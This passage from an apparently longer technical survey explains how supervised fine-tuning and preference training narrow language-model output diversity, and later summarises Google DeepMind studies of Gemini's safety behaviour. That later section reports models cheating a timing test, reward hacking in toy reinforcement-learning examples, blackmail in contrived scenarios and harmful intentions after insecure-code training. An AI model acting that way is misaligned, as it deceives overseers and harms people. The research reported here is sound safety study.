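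The sampling settings may exaggerate the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. This divides the scores by 0.6 before the softmax, which favours tokens that are already likely. Suppose one model splits a choice between two tokens 60 to 40 and another splits it 90 to 10. At a temperature of 1, two samples differ 48 per cent of the time for the first model and 18 per cent for the second. At 0.6, they differ 45 and 5 per cent of the time. Karouzos and colleagues also discarded the least likely tokens once the rest held 95 per cent of the probability, which would remove the second model's less likely token.

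As a check, Karouzos and colleagues also sampled the base model at its recommended temperature of 1. Its average distance was only 11 per cent lower at 0.6, which they consider small compared with Think's 62 per cent. But the base model resembles the first model in this example, so the check cannot show how much the lower temperature reduced the measured variety of the narrower models.

They also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing, by making the Think models answer directly. This changed diversity little on most tasks, but it increased the diversity of some summaries, contrary to their statement that it restored no diversity on any task. For Reddit posts, the final Think model's average distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. For one of the two sets of news articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, against 0.28 for the base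 model. The summaries also became much worse, and on Reddit posts the share that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38 to 13 per cent.

A cleaner experiment shows that one-sided data can narrow a model under SFT, DPO or RLHF. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, always favouring the same side. For example, one answer might put personal choice first and the other the group. Under SFT, three models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on subjects absent from the training data. DPO and RLHF, each tested on one model, also made that side increasingly dominant.

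The models also increasingly gave the trained answer even when a prompt explicitly asked for the other view. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Further training on only that identification task restored much of the ability to switch and left the default answer mostly unchanged. An alternative that has vanished from a model's ordinary answers may therefore be recoverable. The Olmo 3 study did not test this, because it sampled repeated answers to the same prompt without asking for a different answer.

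### Why earlier studies blamed different stages

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, had attributed the loss of diversity to feedback training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had used, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT, but there was no clear difference in how often they contradicted one another. Strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its SFT version, reduced diversity further.

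Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but not with the base model, so they could not tell how much diversity SFT had already removed. Their demonstrations also came from thousands of Reddit users. If SFT reproduces the variety of its data, their SFT model had much more diversity left for RLHF to remove than a model trained on two teachers' outputs. On Reddit summaries, Olmo 3 Think lost 53 per cent of its diversity at SFT and 2 per cent at DPO, while Olmo 3 Instruct lost 24 per cent and 19 per cent. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that the previous generation, OLMo 2, lost diversity at every stage from SFT to reinforcement learning.

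In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), Dang, Baek and colleagues found evidence that SFT itself narrows reasoning. They trained small models on mathematics for ten passes through 30,000 examples. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Over 100 attempts at each GSM8K problem, later versions of Gemma-2-2B increasingly repeated one line of reasoning, with the same sequence of calculations.

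They explain the fall in pass@k through how unevenly failures spread across problems. For two attempts, the relationship is exact:

pass@2 = 1 − (average failure rate)² − variance of the failure rate

Both models in the earlier example have a pass@1 of 0.5. The model that solves each problem half of the time has no variance and a pass@2 of 0.75, while the model that always solves the first problem and never the second has a variance of 0.25 and a pass@2 of 0.5. Longer SFT moved the models towards the second case, because a model that settles on one answer to a problem gets it right almost always or almost never.

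Averaging the weights of an early and a late version of the model largely restored pass@k and also raised pass@1, so the narrowing was not necessary for accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a broader set of reasoning examples, the answers still became more alike, but pass@k improved more slowly instead of falling.

The length of training seems to matter as much as the choice of SFT. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three versions of a model trained with different amounts of SFT. Between the second and the third, pass@1 on MATH-500 rose only from 15.2 to 15.8 per cent, while the gap between pass@k and pass@1 shrank from 15.3 to 11.2 points. Entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024, so the third version usually put nearly all the probability on one next token.

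Another proof by Dang and colleagues, about reinforcement learning, completes the argument about chance shifts in right-only training. In a simplified setting with several equally good answers and one bad one, training without a KL penalty ends with all the probability on a single good answer. Training with the penalty preserves the variety among good answers but doesn't increase it, because they keep their original proportions. If A and B start at 0.40 and 0.30, their ratio stays at four to three.

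Real training stops long before that limit, and Think's diversity rose slightly during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also found no consistent loss in pass@5 or pass@10 in models trained with reinforcement learning.

### Comparisons that force a winner

DPO cut Instruct's diversity by 23 points even though it supplies the contrast that demonstrations lack. One possible reason is that a preference pair needs a winner even when both answers are good. DPO applies the pairwise comparison loss to βm, where β is a constant and m measures how far the ratio between two answers has moved from its value in the reference model:

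m = log [π(A) / π(B)] − log [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)]

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under the reference copy. If one person marks A as better than B, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so nothing in the loss prevents B from becoming less and less likely.

Collecting more opinions helps less than expected because DPO can amplify a small preference, as RLHF did in the sycophancy example. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer A to B. The loss is then lowest when σ(βm) is 0.55, so βm is about 0.2. If β is 0.1, m is about 2, and the ratio of A's probability to B's becomes about 7.4 times what it was before DPO.

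Tie-aware DPO lets annotators mark two answers as equally good. A tie pulls m towards zero, so the model keeps the ratio it started with. DivPO instead changes how pairs are chosen, taking a rare good answer as the winner and a common bad one as the loser from several sampled answers. If a model explains the seasons with good answer A four times, good answer B once and bad answer C three times, DivPO would favour B over C and leave A out of the pair.

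Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, set an explicit target for the balance between good answers. Their method trains agents, models that carry out a task in several steps. It returns to a point in the middle of a successful attempt, has a larger model try different actions from there, and records which of them still lead to success. Each successful action j then gets a target share

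q(j) ∝ q_ref(j)^α

where q_ref(j) is the action's share of the reference model's probability among the successful actions. With α at 1 the original proportions stay, as with a tie, and with α at 0 all successful actions become equally likely. Ko and colleagues use 0.5. Suppose an agent shopping for a laptop charger goes through a brand's page 80 per cent of the time and through a filtered search 20 per cent, and both work. The square roots of these shares are in the ratio of two to one, so the targets are 67 and 33 per cent. The loss is lowest when the model matches that ratio, and it still pushes successful actions above failed ones.

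Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on navigation tasks, puzzles and online shopping. Models trained with their method had the highest success rates and produced the most distinct successful routes per attempt, ahead of models trained on the same data with DPO, versions of DivPO and two forms of tie-aware DPO. The number of distinct successful routes per attempt also rises with the success rate, so it doesn't measure diversity alone. The models trained with their method also recovered more often after the researchers replaced one of their actions, which is a practical benefit of having learned a second route.

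Collecting alternatives at the same decision point produced much of the gain in success. It added 5 and 16 percentage points on two of the benchmarks, and it added 8 and 16 points to ordinary DPO. The method needs an automatic test of success and a stronger model to supply the alternatives, neither of which is always available for open-ended advice.

For questions where people reasonably disagree, Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer decide how often each view should appear. A language model classifies answers by the view they express, and training raises the reward while keeping the views near their target shares. They prove that the ideal result differs from that of RLHF only in those shares, with the same distribution of answers within each view. In the seasons example, A and B express the same view, so setting target shares would not help keep both.

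## Survey answers and programs: when more demonstrations restore variety

If SFT reproduces whatever variety its demonstrations contain, developers could protect variety by collecting answers from more people, without changing the loss. Skobelev and colleagues tested this idea on survey answers and computer programs, after working out how far a model's variety can differ from that of the people it imitates.

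### The chance that two answers match

For a distribution p of answers, the chance that two separate draws match, which Skobelev and colleagues call the collision probability, is

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

Suppose half of all people explain the seasons with answer A and the other half with answer B. Two people then match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. If a model gives A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, two of its answers match with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The collision ratio compares the two:

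R = C(model) / C(people) = 0.68 / 0.50 = 1.36

An R above 1 indicates mode collapse. An R below 1 means the model's answers vary more than people's, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion. The effective number of answers is one divided by C, which here is 2 for the people and about 1.5 for the model.

The KL divergence in this example is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. Their bound on the gap between the two collision probabilities is the square root of this, about 0.47, and the actual gap is 0.18.

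Whether two answers match depends only on the pair, so the proof compares the two distributions over pairs. The probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. By a standard result, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The divergence between pairs of independent answers is twice the divergence between single answers, so the probability of a match differs by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence. The argument also works if a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces exact matching.

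The bound is weak for long answers because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer has a total divergence of 1, and the bound then allows a gap of any size.

### How limited data can push variety either way

Imagine training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of demonstrations. Write q for the distribution that one run produces, and b for the average of q over all runs minus the true distribution p. Then

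average C(q) − C(p) = variance + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y)

The variance term adds up how much each answer's probability fluctuates between runs. The second term is the squared bias. The third, the alignment term, is positive when training leaves too much probability on answers that are common among people and negative when it leaves too little.

Suppose 70 per cent of people answer A and 30 per cent answer B. The collision probability is then 0.58. The table shows three invented cases, each with two equally likely training runs.

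| Probability of A in the two runs | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.045 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.045 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

In the first case, the runs are right on average, but the run at 0.9 loses more variety than the run at 0.5 gains. In the second, the model has barely moved from an even split, so it is too varied. In the third, the model started out favouring the popular answer and still does.

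The error can therefore go in either direction, which is what Skobelev and colleagues mean by saying that SFT has no built-in bias towards mode collapse. But too little variety is more likely than too much, because two of the three terms can only make answers more repetitive. Even a method that is right on average will therefore produce too little variety from a finite sample.

They give an exact formula for the simplest such method, a lookup table that records how often each answer appeared for each prompt:

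average R = 1 + (N − 1) / n

Here N is the effective number of answers among people, and n is the number of demonstrations for that prompt. With 100 equally likely answers and 1,000 demonstrations, R averages about 1.10. With one demonstration, R is 100, because the table repeats the only answer in its data. Li and colleagues feared this collapse from training on a single target. The formula doesn't apply to neural networks, which share parameters between prompts, so only experiments can show how much the sharing helps.

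### Two invented languages

The first experiment used two artificial languages with known next-token probabilities. For each language, Skobelev and colleagues trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes, which let them measure all three terms.

In one language, the models started from random parameters and were far too varied before training, with an average R of about 0.24. After training on the smallest dataset, 32,000 sequences, they were still too varied, but at most larger sizes they were too repetitive. In the other language, the models had first learned to favour 32 common tokens, which gave an R of about 5.2. Fine-tuning on 500 sequences lowered R only to about 4.5. The alignment term accounted for at most 31 per cent of the excess repetition, and the rest came from variance and squared bias.

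The models erred in both directions, but those whose answers varied too much had been trained from scratch, so their results are a poor guide to fine-tuning a model that already has strong tendencies.

### More than 176,000 survey respondents

The second experiment used opinions from two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and from 22 countries in the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a survey question with lettered options. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the letters with how often two real respondents from the same demographic group agreed. They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters by adjusting a set of added weights that amounted to less than 1 per cent of each model.

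The table gives the range of median R across the three surveys. The middle column is the highest median at any dataset size.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest during the sweep | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 1.92–1.95 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 2.19–2.72 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.18–1.97 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99–1.10 | 1.34–2.22 | 0.99–1.02 |

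Three of the four models began with clear mode collapse, and all four ended almost exactly at the human level of variety. The exception, Qwen3.5-2B, started with about the right variety. On the General Social Survey, fine-tuning it on a small number of demonstrations removed more than half of that variety, and fine-tuning on more demonstrations restored it. A developer who stopped at the small dataset would have concluded that SFT causes mode collapse, which was true for that dataset size.

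With more than roughly 3,000 examples, each consisting of one respondent's answer to one question, the median stayed within 10 per cent of the human level for every model and survey. The researchers evaluated 18,270 combinations of question and demographic group on the General Social Survey, so 3,000 examples could have covered at most about a sixth of them. Most of the variety must have carried over from other prompts. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn variety from data with at most one answer per prompt, provided that similar prompts receive different answers.

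A multiple-choice survey is an easy case, though, because the prompt lists every acceptable answer and the model only has to learn how to spread its probability over a few letters.

A correct R doesn't guarantee a correct distribution. If 80 per cent of people answer A and 20 per cent B, a model with the shares reversed has an R of 1. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured total variation distance. Its median was between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning. With the full data it fell to between 0.06 and 0.11, so the models had learned which answers were common as well as how varied they were. Median ratios stayed between 1.01 and 1.08 when the researchers compared the models only with respondents who were not in the training data.

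### Programs from a coding contest archive

Two people almost never write the same program character for character, so the third experiment used a similarity score. The researchers took Python programs from CodeNet, an archive of contest submissions, and kept those that the contest had accepted. They converted each program into a tree of operations, ignoring comments and variable names, and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another:

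similarity = 1 − edits / (total number of nodes in both trees)

Two of the accepted programs have 34 nodes each and differ by two edits, so their similarity is 1 − 2/68, or 0.97. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem before and after fine-tuning. The table compares the same problems at both stages.

| Model | R before | R after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
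| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |

The ratios for all four models moved towards 1, two from above and two from below. But the two models that started out too varied mostly failed to write valid Python, so their excess variety may reflect broken output more than a wide range of good ideas. The settings also differed, since Qwen3.5-4B by default reasoned at length before answering and the other Qwen model did not. The ratio also counts any program that Python can parse, whether or not it solves the problem, while the human programs had all passed.

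### A matched population includes its mistakes

In all three experiments, variety converged to that of whoever produced the data, which for the survey answers was more than 176,000 people. If a single model writes every demonstration, the same theory predicts convergence to that model's habits. This fits the large loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3 Think after training on two teachers' answers. So these results don't support the common practice of fine-tuning on one strong model's output.

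Opinion survey questions also have no wrong answers, whereas most other questions do. Among the 100 people who explained the seasons, 30 of whom gave the misconception C, the collision probability is 0.38. A model that matches them has a ratio R of 1. The more truthful model, which gave C only 1 per cent of the time, has an R of about 1.35, which counts as mode collapse by this measure. The ratio is useful when a model should match the population, as in simulating survey respondents, but an assistant that should give correct answers needs to differ from the population to some extent.

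### Raising the temperature afterwards

A developer with narrow data could instead sample at a higher temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities. This can bring R to any value in a wide range, but Skobelev and colleagues prove that it never changes the model's ranking of its answers. Suppose a model gives A 90 per cent, the misconception C 7 per cent and the acceptable B 3 per cent. At a temperature of 2, B rises to about 12 per cent and C to about 19 per cent.

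Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found that rankings of this kind are common. At a given point in a text, they tried many possible next tokens, let the model complete each version, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Good tokens appeared far down the ranking, mixed with bad ones. When they set a cut-off so that 80 per cent of the tokens it kept were good, it excluded most of the good tokens. Larger models did not reliably do better. They also proved that such losses compound over a long answer. The study examined finished models, so it doesn't show how much of the problem SFT caused, but it suggests that variety lost in training is hard to recover safely by sampling.

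### Softer targets from the same model

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, put the blame on the loss. (They are a different group from the Zhu, Xia and colleagues who trained models on wrong solutions.) Like Li and colleagues, they argue that SFT suppresses valid continuations that the model already knew. Their remedy, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), replaces the single correct token with a spread of probabilities that the model itself supplies:

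1. Make two copies of the model, a student and a teacher.
2. Give the student the question. Give the teacher the question, the demonstrated answer, and an instruction to repeat that answer.
3. Take both through the demonstrated answer one token at a time, recording each copy's probabilities for the next token. Neither copy writes anything of its own.
4. Adjust the student to reduce KL(teacher‖student) at every token.
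5. Update the teacher to 99 per cent of its old weights and 1 per cent of the student's, then repeat.

For example, suppose the demonstration uses the word "weight" where "mass" would also work. The student assigns probability 0.5 to "weight", 0.4 to "mass" and 0.1 to everything else. SFT would raise the score of "weight" by 0.5 and lower the score of "mass" by 0.4. If the teacher, given the answer, assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, GCD changes the two scores by only +0.1 and −0.1, and it stops changing them when the student matches the teacher.

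The researchers measured the effect on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they had trained to write requests to software tools. They looked at about 200 training prompts, and only at positions where the initial teacher gave the demonstrated token a probability below 85 per cent.

| Average probability | Before training | After SFT | After GCD | Initial teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated token | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
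| The untrained model's top alternatives | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The SFT column supports their diagnosis, since almost nothing of the alternatives remained. GCD kept twice as much, but still only 0.10 out of an original 0.88. The student overshoots the initial teacher because the teacher gradually moves toward the student.

It is less clear whether the surviving alternatives were worth keeping. The untrained model completed only 34 per cent of the tool tasks, so many of the tokens it ranked highly were probably wrong. One pair of alternatives in the paper is "create" and "get", which are different actions in many software tools.

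On tool use, GCD averaged 66.7 per cent accuracy over five training runs, against 61.1 for SFT. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 63.2 to 69.6, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 66.0 to 66.9. The test has only 97 questions, so six points is about six questions. Averaged over tool use and three sets of science questions, GCD led by 0.6 to 1.8 points on the four models tested.

Two controls suggest that the content of the softer targets matters. Spreading a little probability evenly over the whole vocabulary improved tool use by three points at most, and sometimes made it worse. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original did not help on a separate task of learning recent news.

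The news task trained the models on 400 questions about events too recent for them to know. With both methods, this training sharply lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct dropped from 58.6 to 36.8 with SFT and to 36.5 with GCD. Llama dropped from 54.5 to 38.5 with SFT and to 40.2 with GCD. Keeping more of the model's own alternatives did almost nothing to keep it truthful. Zhu and colleagues scored the new tasks on the model's single most likely answer and didn't measure how much whole answers differ, so the benefit for variety remains an inference from token probabilities.

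This diagnosis and the survey results can both be right. A tool-use dataset contains one consistent way of answering each kind of request, and the model trained on it four times. SFT removes the alternatives because the dataset contains no examples of them. The survey data, by contrast, contain thousands of near-identical prompts with conflicting answers.

### GEM, a loss that eases off sooner

Li and colleagues' method, game-theoretic entropy maximization (GEM), needs neither a teacher nor extra data. The full version works as follows at each token:

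1. The model computes its probabilities f.
2. GEM makes a sharper copy q by raising each probability to the power 1/β and rescaling the results to add up to 1.
3. Training raises the demonstrated token's score by one minus its probability in q, and lowers every other token's score by that token's own probability in q.

When β is 1, the copy is identical to f and the method is plain SFT. As β approaches 0, the method becomes the simple version that takes score only from the top-ranked token. Li and colleagues used 0.7.

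GEM's sharper copy makes the push toward the demonstrated token fade earlier. Suppose that token has reached a probability of 0.90 and a single alternative has 0.10. SFT still pushes with a strength of 0.10, but in GEM's copy the demonstrated token is already at 0.96, so the push is only 0.04. Unlikely tokens also lose less probability, because sharpening makes their probabilities in the copy even smaller.

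If the data are varied and unlimited, training settles when q equals p, the demonstrators' distribution, so f is proportional to p^β. The model is then more varied than the demonstrators, including in its mistakes. An error that they make 1 per cent of the time would occur almost 4 per cent of the time in the model's answers.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* proves that GEM is equivalent to SFT on the sharpened probabilities. In the limit of training, a GEM model is therefore the same as an SFT model sampled at a higher temperature, about 1.43 when β is 0.7. In practice, fine-tuning stops well before that limit, so the two can differ.

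Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with each loss. The chat figures are win rates against GPT-4, with a reward model choosing the best of the 32 answers.

| Test | SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, one answer | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Chat, best of 32 | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval, 100 attempts | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| GSM8K, most likely answer | 49.7 | 51.3 |
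| GSM8K, 16 attempts | 88.8 | 91.1 |

GEM made little difference to single answers in chat and code, but when the model could try repeatedly, it gained 3 points in chat and 7 in code. The paper's introduction gives somewhat higher gains of 5 and 8. The GEM and SFT models both sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so a higher temperature for the SFT model might have closed part of the gap. GEM also caused less forgetting, with an average drop of 0.3 points on six general tests compared with 1.5 for SFT.

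A result in the same paper fits the survey experiment. Plain SFT on UltraFeedback barely narrowed the range of the model's answers, with the average difference in meaning between them falling from 14.2 to 13.9 on a scale of 100. Several models had written the responses in that dataset.

Later tests by other groups were less favourable to GEM. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* trained six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with one response each, and measured the overlap in wording between a model's answers to the same prompt. On short open-ended prompts, OLMo-2-13B's overlap rose from 13.9 to 45.0 with SFT but only to 27.0 with GEM, with slightly lower quality. On GSM8K, however, the share of problems that three mathematics models solved at least once was 4 to 6 points lower with GEM than with SFT. The paper's own loss, TOFU, gives more weight to demonstrated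 tokens to which the model assigns low probability. With TOFU, OLMo-2's overlap was lower still, at 21.3, and all three mathematics models solved more of the GSM8K problems than with SFT.

*SED-SFT* also found that GEM had lower average accuracy than SFT on eight mathematics tests with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 20.6 per cent against 22.3. Variety is supposed to help reinforcement learning, but the gap widened after it, to 32.7 against 35.7. The paper attributes this to GEM encouraging variety everywhere, including at tokens where only one choice is right, such as the result of 5 times 3. The paper's own method adds a penalty that pulls the demonstrated token's probability towards one half, but only at the roughly 30 per cent of tokens where the model's two most likely options leave the most probability for others. This raised the Llama score after reinforcement learning to 37.7. The score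 was 35.7, the same as for SFT, when the penalty covered half of the tokens, and 34.2 when it covered 80 per cent.

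## Gemini: how much safety behaviour comes from imitation

Imitation can shape how a model behaves even on prompts unlike any in its training data. The strongest evidence comes from *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026), by Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They reported that pretraining and SFT together seem to account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. They had expected later stages, such as reinforcement learning, to matter more.

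### SFT-only models and production models

The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, fine-tuned them on the Gemini SFT data and stopped there. It then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through the later stages. In most of the tests, another language model judged the results:

- Alignment dilemmas: each prompt asks for a decision, and the judge records how often the model makes the wrong one and how often it recognises the prompt as a test.
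- ODCV, a benchmark in which the model uses tools under pressure to perform, and good performance conflicts with ethics.
- Refusals: how often the model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, and how often it gives unsafe answers to harmful ones.
- Cheating: the model has to speed up a program, timed by a script that it can't edit, and the judge records how often it cheats.
- Ordinary use: the judge looks for a list of behaviours in the model's reasoning and answers on 50,000 random, anonymised user prompts from AI Studio.

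The post plots the scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals and calls the two kinds of model "remarkably similar", but gives no numerical summary of the differences.

The user prompts are weaker evidence than one would expect from so many prompts. As Google DeepMind notes, many of the flagged cases are probably false alarms, which make any two models look more alike than they are. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1 per cent of one model's answers and 0.3 per cent of the other's, and the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The measured rates would be 2.1 and 2.3 per cent, which look nearly equal even though the true rates differ threefold.

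The team does not extend its claim to other model families and says that future versions of Gemini may differ. It also reports no scores for the pretrained models alone, so the comparison can't show how much of the safety behaviour comes from pretraining and how much from SFT. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining text about AI affects a model's later alignment, and that post-training weakens this effect without removing it.

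One reader of the post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. The comparison can't rule this out, because the scores would look the same whether SFT had taught the model a lot of safety behaviour or the later stages had added very little.

### How demonstrations affect answers they never mention

The SFT loss on one prompt doesn't rank the answers that weren't demonstrated, but the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one also affects its answers to others. This effect could make unsafe answers less likely in Gemini, although it made rejected replies more likely in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

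*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one account of what a model generalises from demonstrations. A pretrained model can imitate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the assistant. Each demonstration makes the assistant more like a character who would give that answer to that prompt.

Suppose a model starts with equal weight on a careful character and a careless one. When asked about the seasons, the careful one gives misconception C in 2 per cent of its answers and the careless one in 40 per cent, so the model gives it in 21 per cent. If we then train the model on ten accurate answers about other subjects, each twice as likely to come from the careful character, the odds in favour of that character become 2^10, or 1,024 to one. The misconception falls to about 2 per cent, even though no demonstration mentioned the seasons and no one marked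 an answer as wrong.

The account also fits some unwelcome results. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, since a person who plants vulnerabilities is more likely to be malicious. The effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because the code then shows only that the writer follows instructions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains an assistant's behaviour, and the Gemini comparison did not test it.

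*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFT mostly removes unreliable word patterns and rarely adds reliable new ones. That would fit the idea that SFT selects from what pretraining has already taught. But the fine-tuned models had already been instruction-trained, and two of the three datasets covered only emotions and law, so the study has little bearing on how SFT shapes the safety of a pretrained model.

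### Why later training may change little

Open models show a similar pattern, which may come from their training data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on contested subjects and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. Of the WildChat answers they sampled, 72 per cent were neutral.

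Preference training on a standard dataset then changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal. That description fits DPO, where no shift on the three subjects they tabulate exceeded 13 points, but it fits PPO and SimPO less well, since their largest shifts were 20 and 27 points. The researchers attribute the small changes to the preference pairs, whose chosen and rejected answers usually differed in style but took much the same stance, so the pairs contained almost no contrast in values.

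To test this, they built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answer was the chosen one, support on immigration rose by 53 points under DPO and 15 under SimPO, but did not change under PPO, probably because of its KL penalty. So preference training can change values if the paired answers differ in values and the method lets the model move far enough from its starting point.

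Reinforcement learning can even strengthen a trait that doesn't affect the reward. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026) gives the example of a model that earns the same reward whether it finishes a coding task happily or in distress. In the simplest version, each option's score changes by its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. If the model succeeds happily 30 per cent of the time, succeeds in distress 20 per cent and fails the rest of the time, a step of size 1 raises the scores of the two successful outcomes by 0.15 and 0.10 respectively. The ratio of their probabilities grows from 1.5 to about 1.58, and it keeps growing with further training.

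The starting point matters less when the reward favours one behaviour. In another of Geodesic's examples, cheating always earns the full reward while honest work earns 0.8 on average, and enough training produces cheating even from a good starting point. Geodesic doesn't offer these examples as proof about language models, but they suggest that the similar scores on the Gemini cheating test are more surprising than those on the dilemmas, because rewards for working programs can favour cheating directly.

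### Contrast that enters through the data

Google's post does not say who or what wrote the demonstrations. But the team's companion post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), traces some of Gemini's traits to the teacher, the model that wrote its SFT answers. It also says that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher has it, for instance through reinforcement learning. If a teacher has learned from comparisons which answers to avoid, a student that imitates it can learn to avoid them too, without seeing any of them.

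Selection has a similar effect. Suppose a teacher explains the seasons accurately 70 per cent of the time, gives the misconception 20 per cent of the time and writes nonsense the other 10 per cent. A reviewer discards all the nonsense and nine tenths of the misconceptions. The misconception makes up 2 of every 72 remaining answers, or about 3 per cent, and a model that matches the data will give it at that rate. The reviewer's judgements supplied the contrast between better and worse answers, as the reward model did when it picked the best of an imitation model's Reddit summaries.

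The next post in the series, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, describes a procedure of this kind. To teach Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits, the team had a language model draft answers, then criticise and rewrite them before training. The team advises developers with limited budgets to save their best models for the rewriting, and suggests this may help because criticising an answer is easier than writing one.

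The Gemini comparison is therefore good evidence that SFT can pass on safety behaviour, but not that anyone could have produced the demonstrations without judging worse answers.

### Deleting the demonstrations of an unwanted trait

If SFT gives a model its traits, one would expect a developer to be able to remove a bad trait by deleting the demonstrations that show it. The companion post reports that this often works "surprisingly poorly". It examines three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone:

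- Negative emotion: the team repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion: the model summarises documents dated 2026, and the judge counts how often it doubts that the year is really 2026. This test has 800 prompts.
- Blackmail: the judge counts how often the model blackmails someone in a highly contrived scenario.

The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with answers from a different source. Flash showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These traits largely disappeared when it was trained on Olmo's original answers or on answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed but depended little on the source of the answers.

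The team then changed the training data for only small groups of prompts. Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date on 734 of the 10,000 prompts. Date confusion disappeared when the student trained on Olmo's answers to these prompts and Gemini's answers to all the others, but it hardly changed when the team dropped the 734 prompts instead. The results were similar for blackmail, using 540 prompts on which one of the models had played a role. In the reverse test, Gemini's answers to just these prompts were enough to produce each trait in a student otherwise trained on Olmo's answers.

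Using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts from one safety dataset, where either model had refused, was enough to increase blackmail, although these answers made up under 1 per cent of the data. Students trained on Olmo's answers noticed the chance to blackmail slightly less often, but they were also the least likely to take it when they noticed, so a failure to notice does not fully explain their lower rate of blackmail.

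The later post on positive traits reports how filtering the training answers affected two stylistic habits. Removing answers that opened by agreeing or disagreeing with the user reduced the share of the model's answers that opened this way from 52 to 41 per cent. Removing those that opened with emotional reassurance reduced that habit from 26 to 20 per cent. Each habit fell by less than a quarter, though some of what remained may come from the ordinary SFT data in the mix.

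### Explanations for the failure

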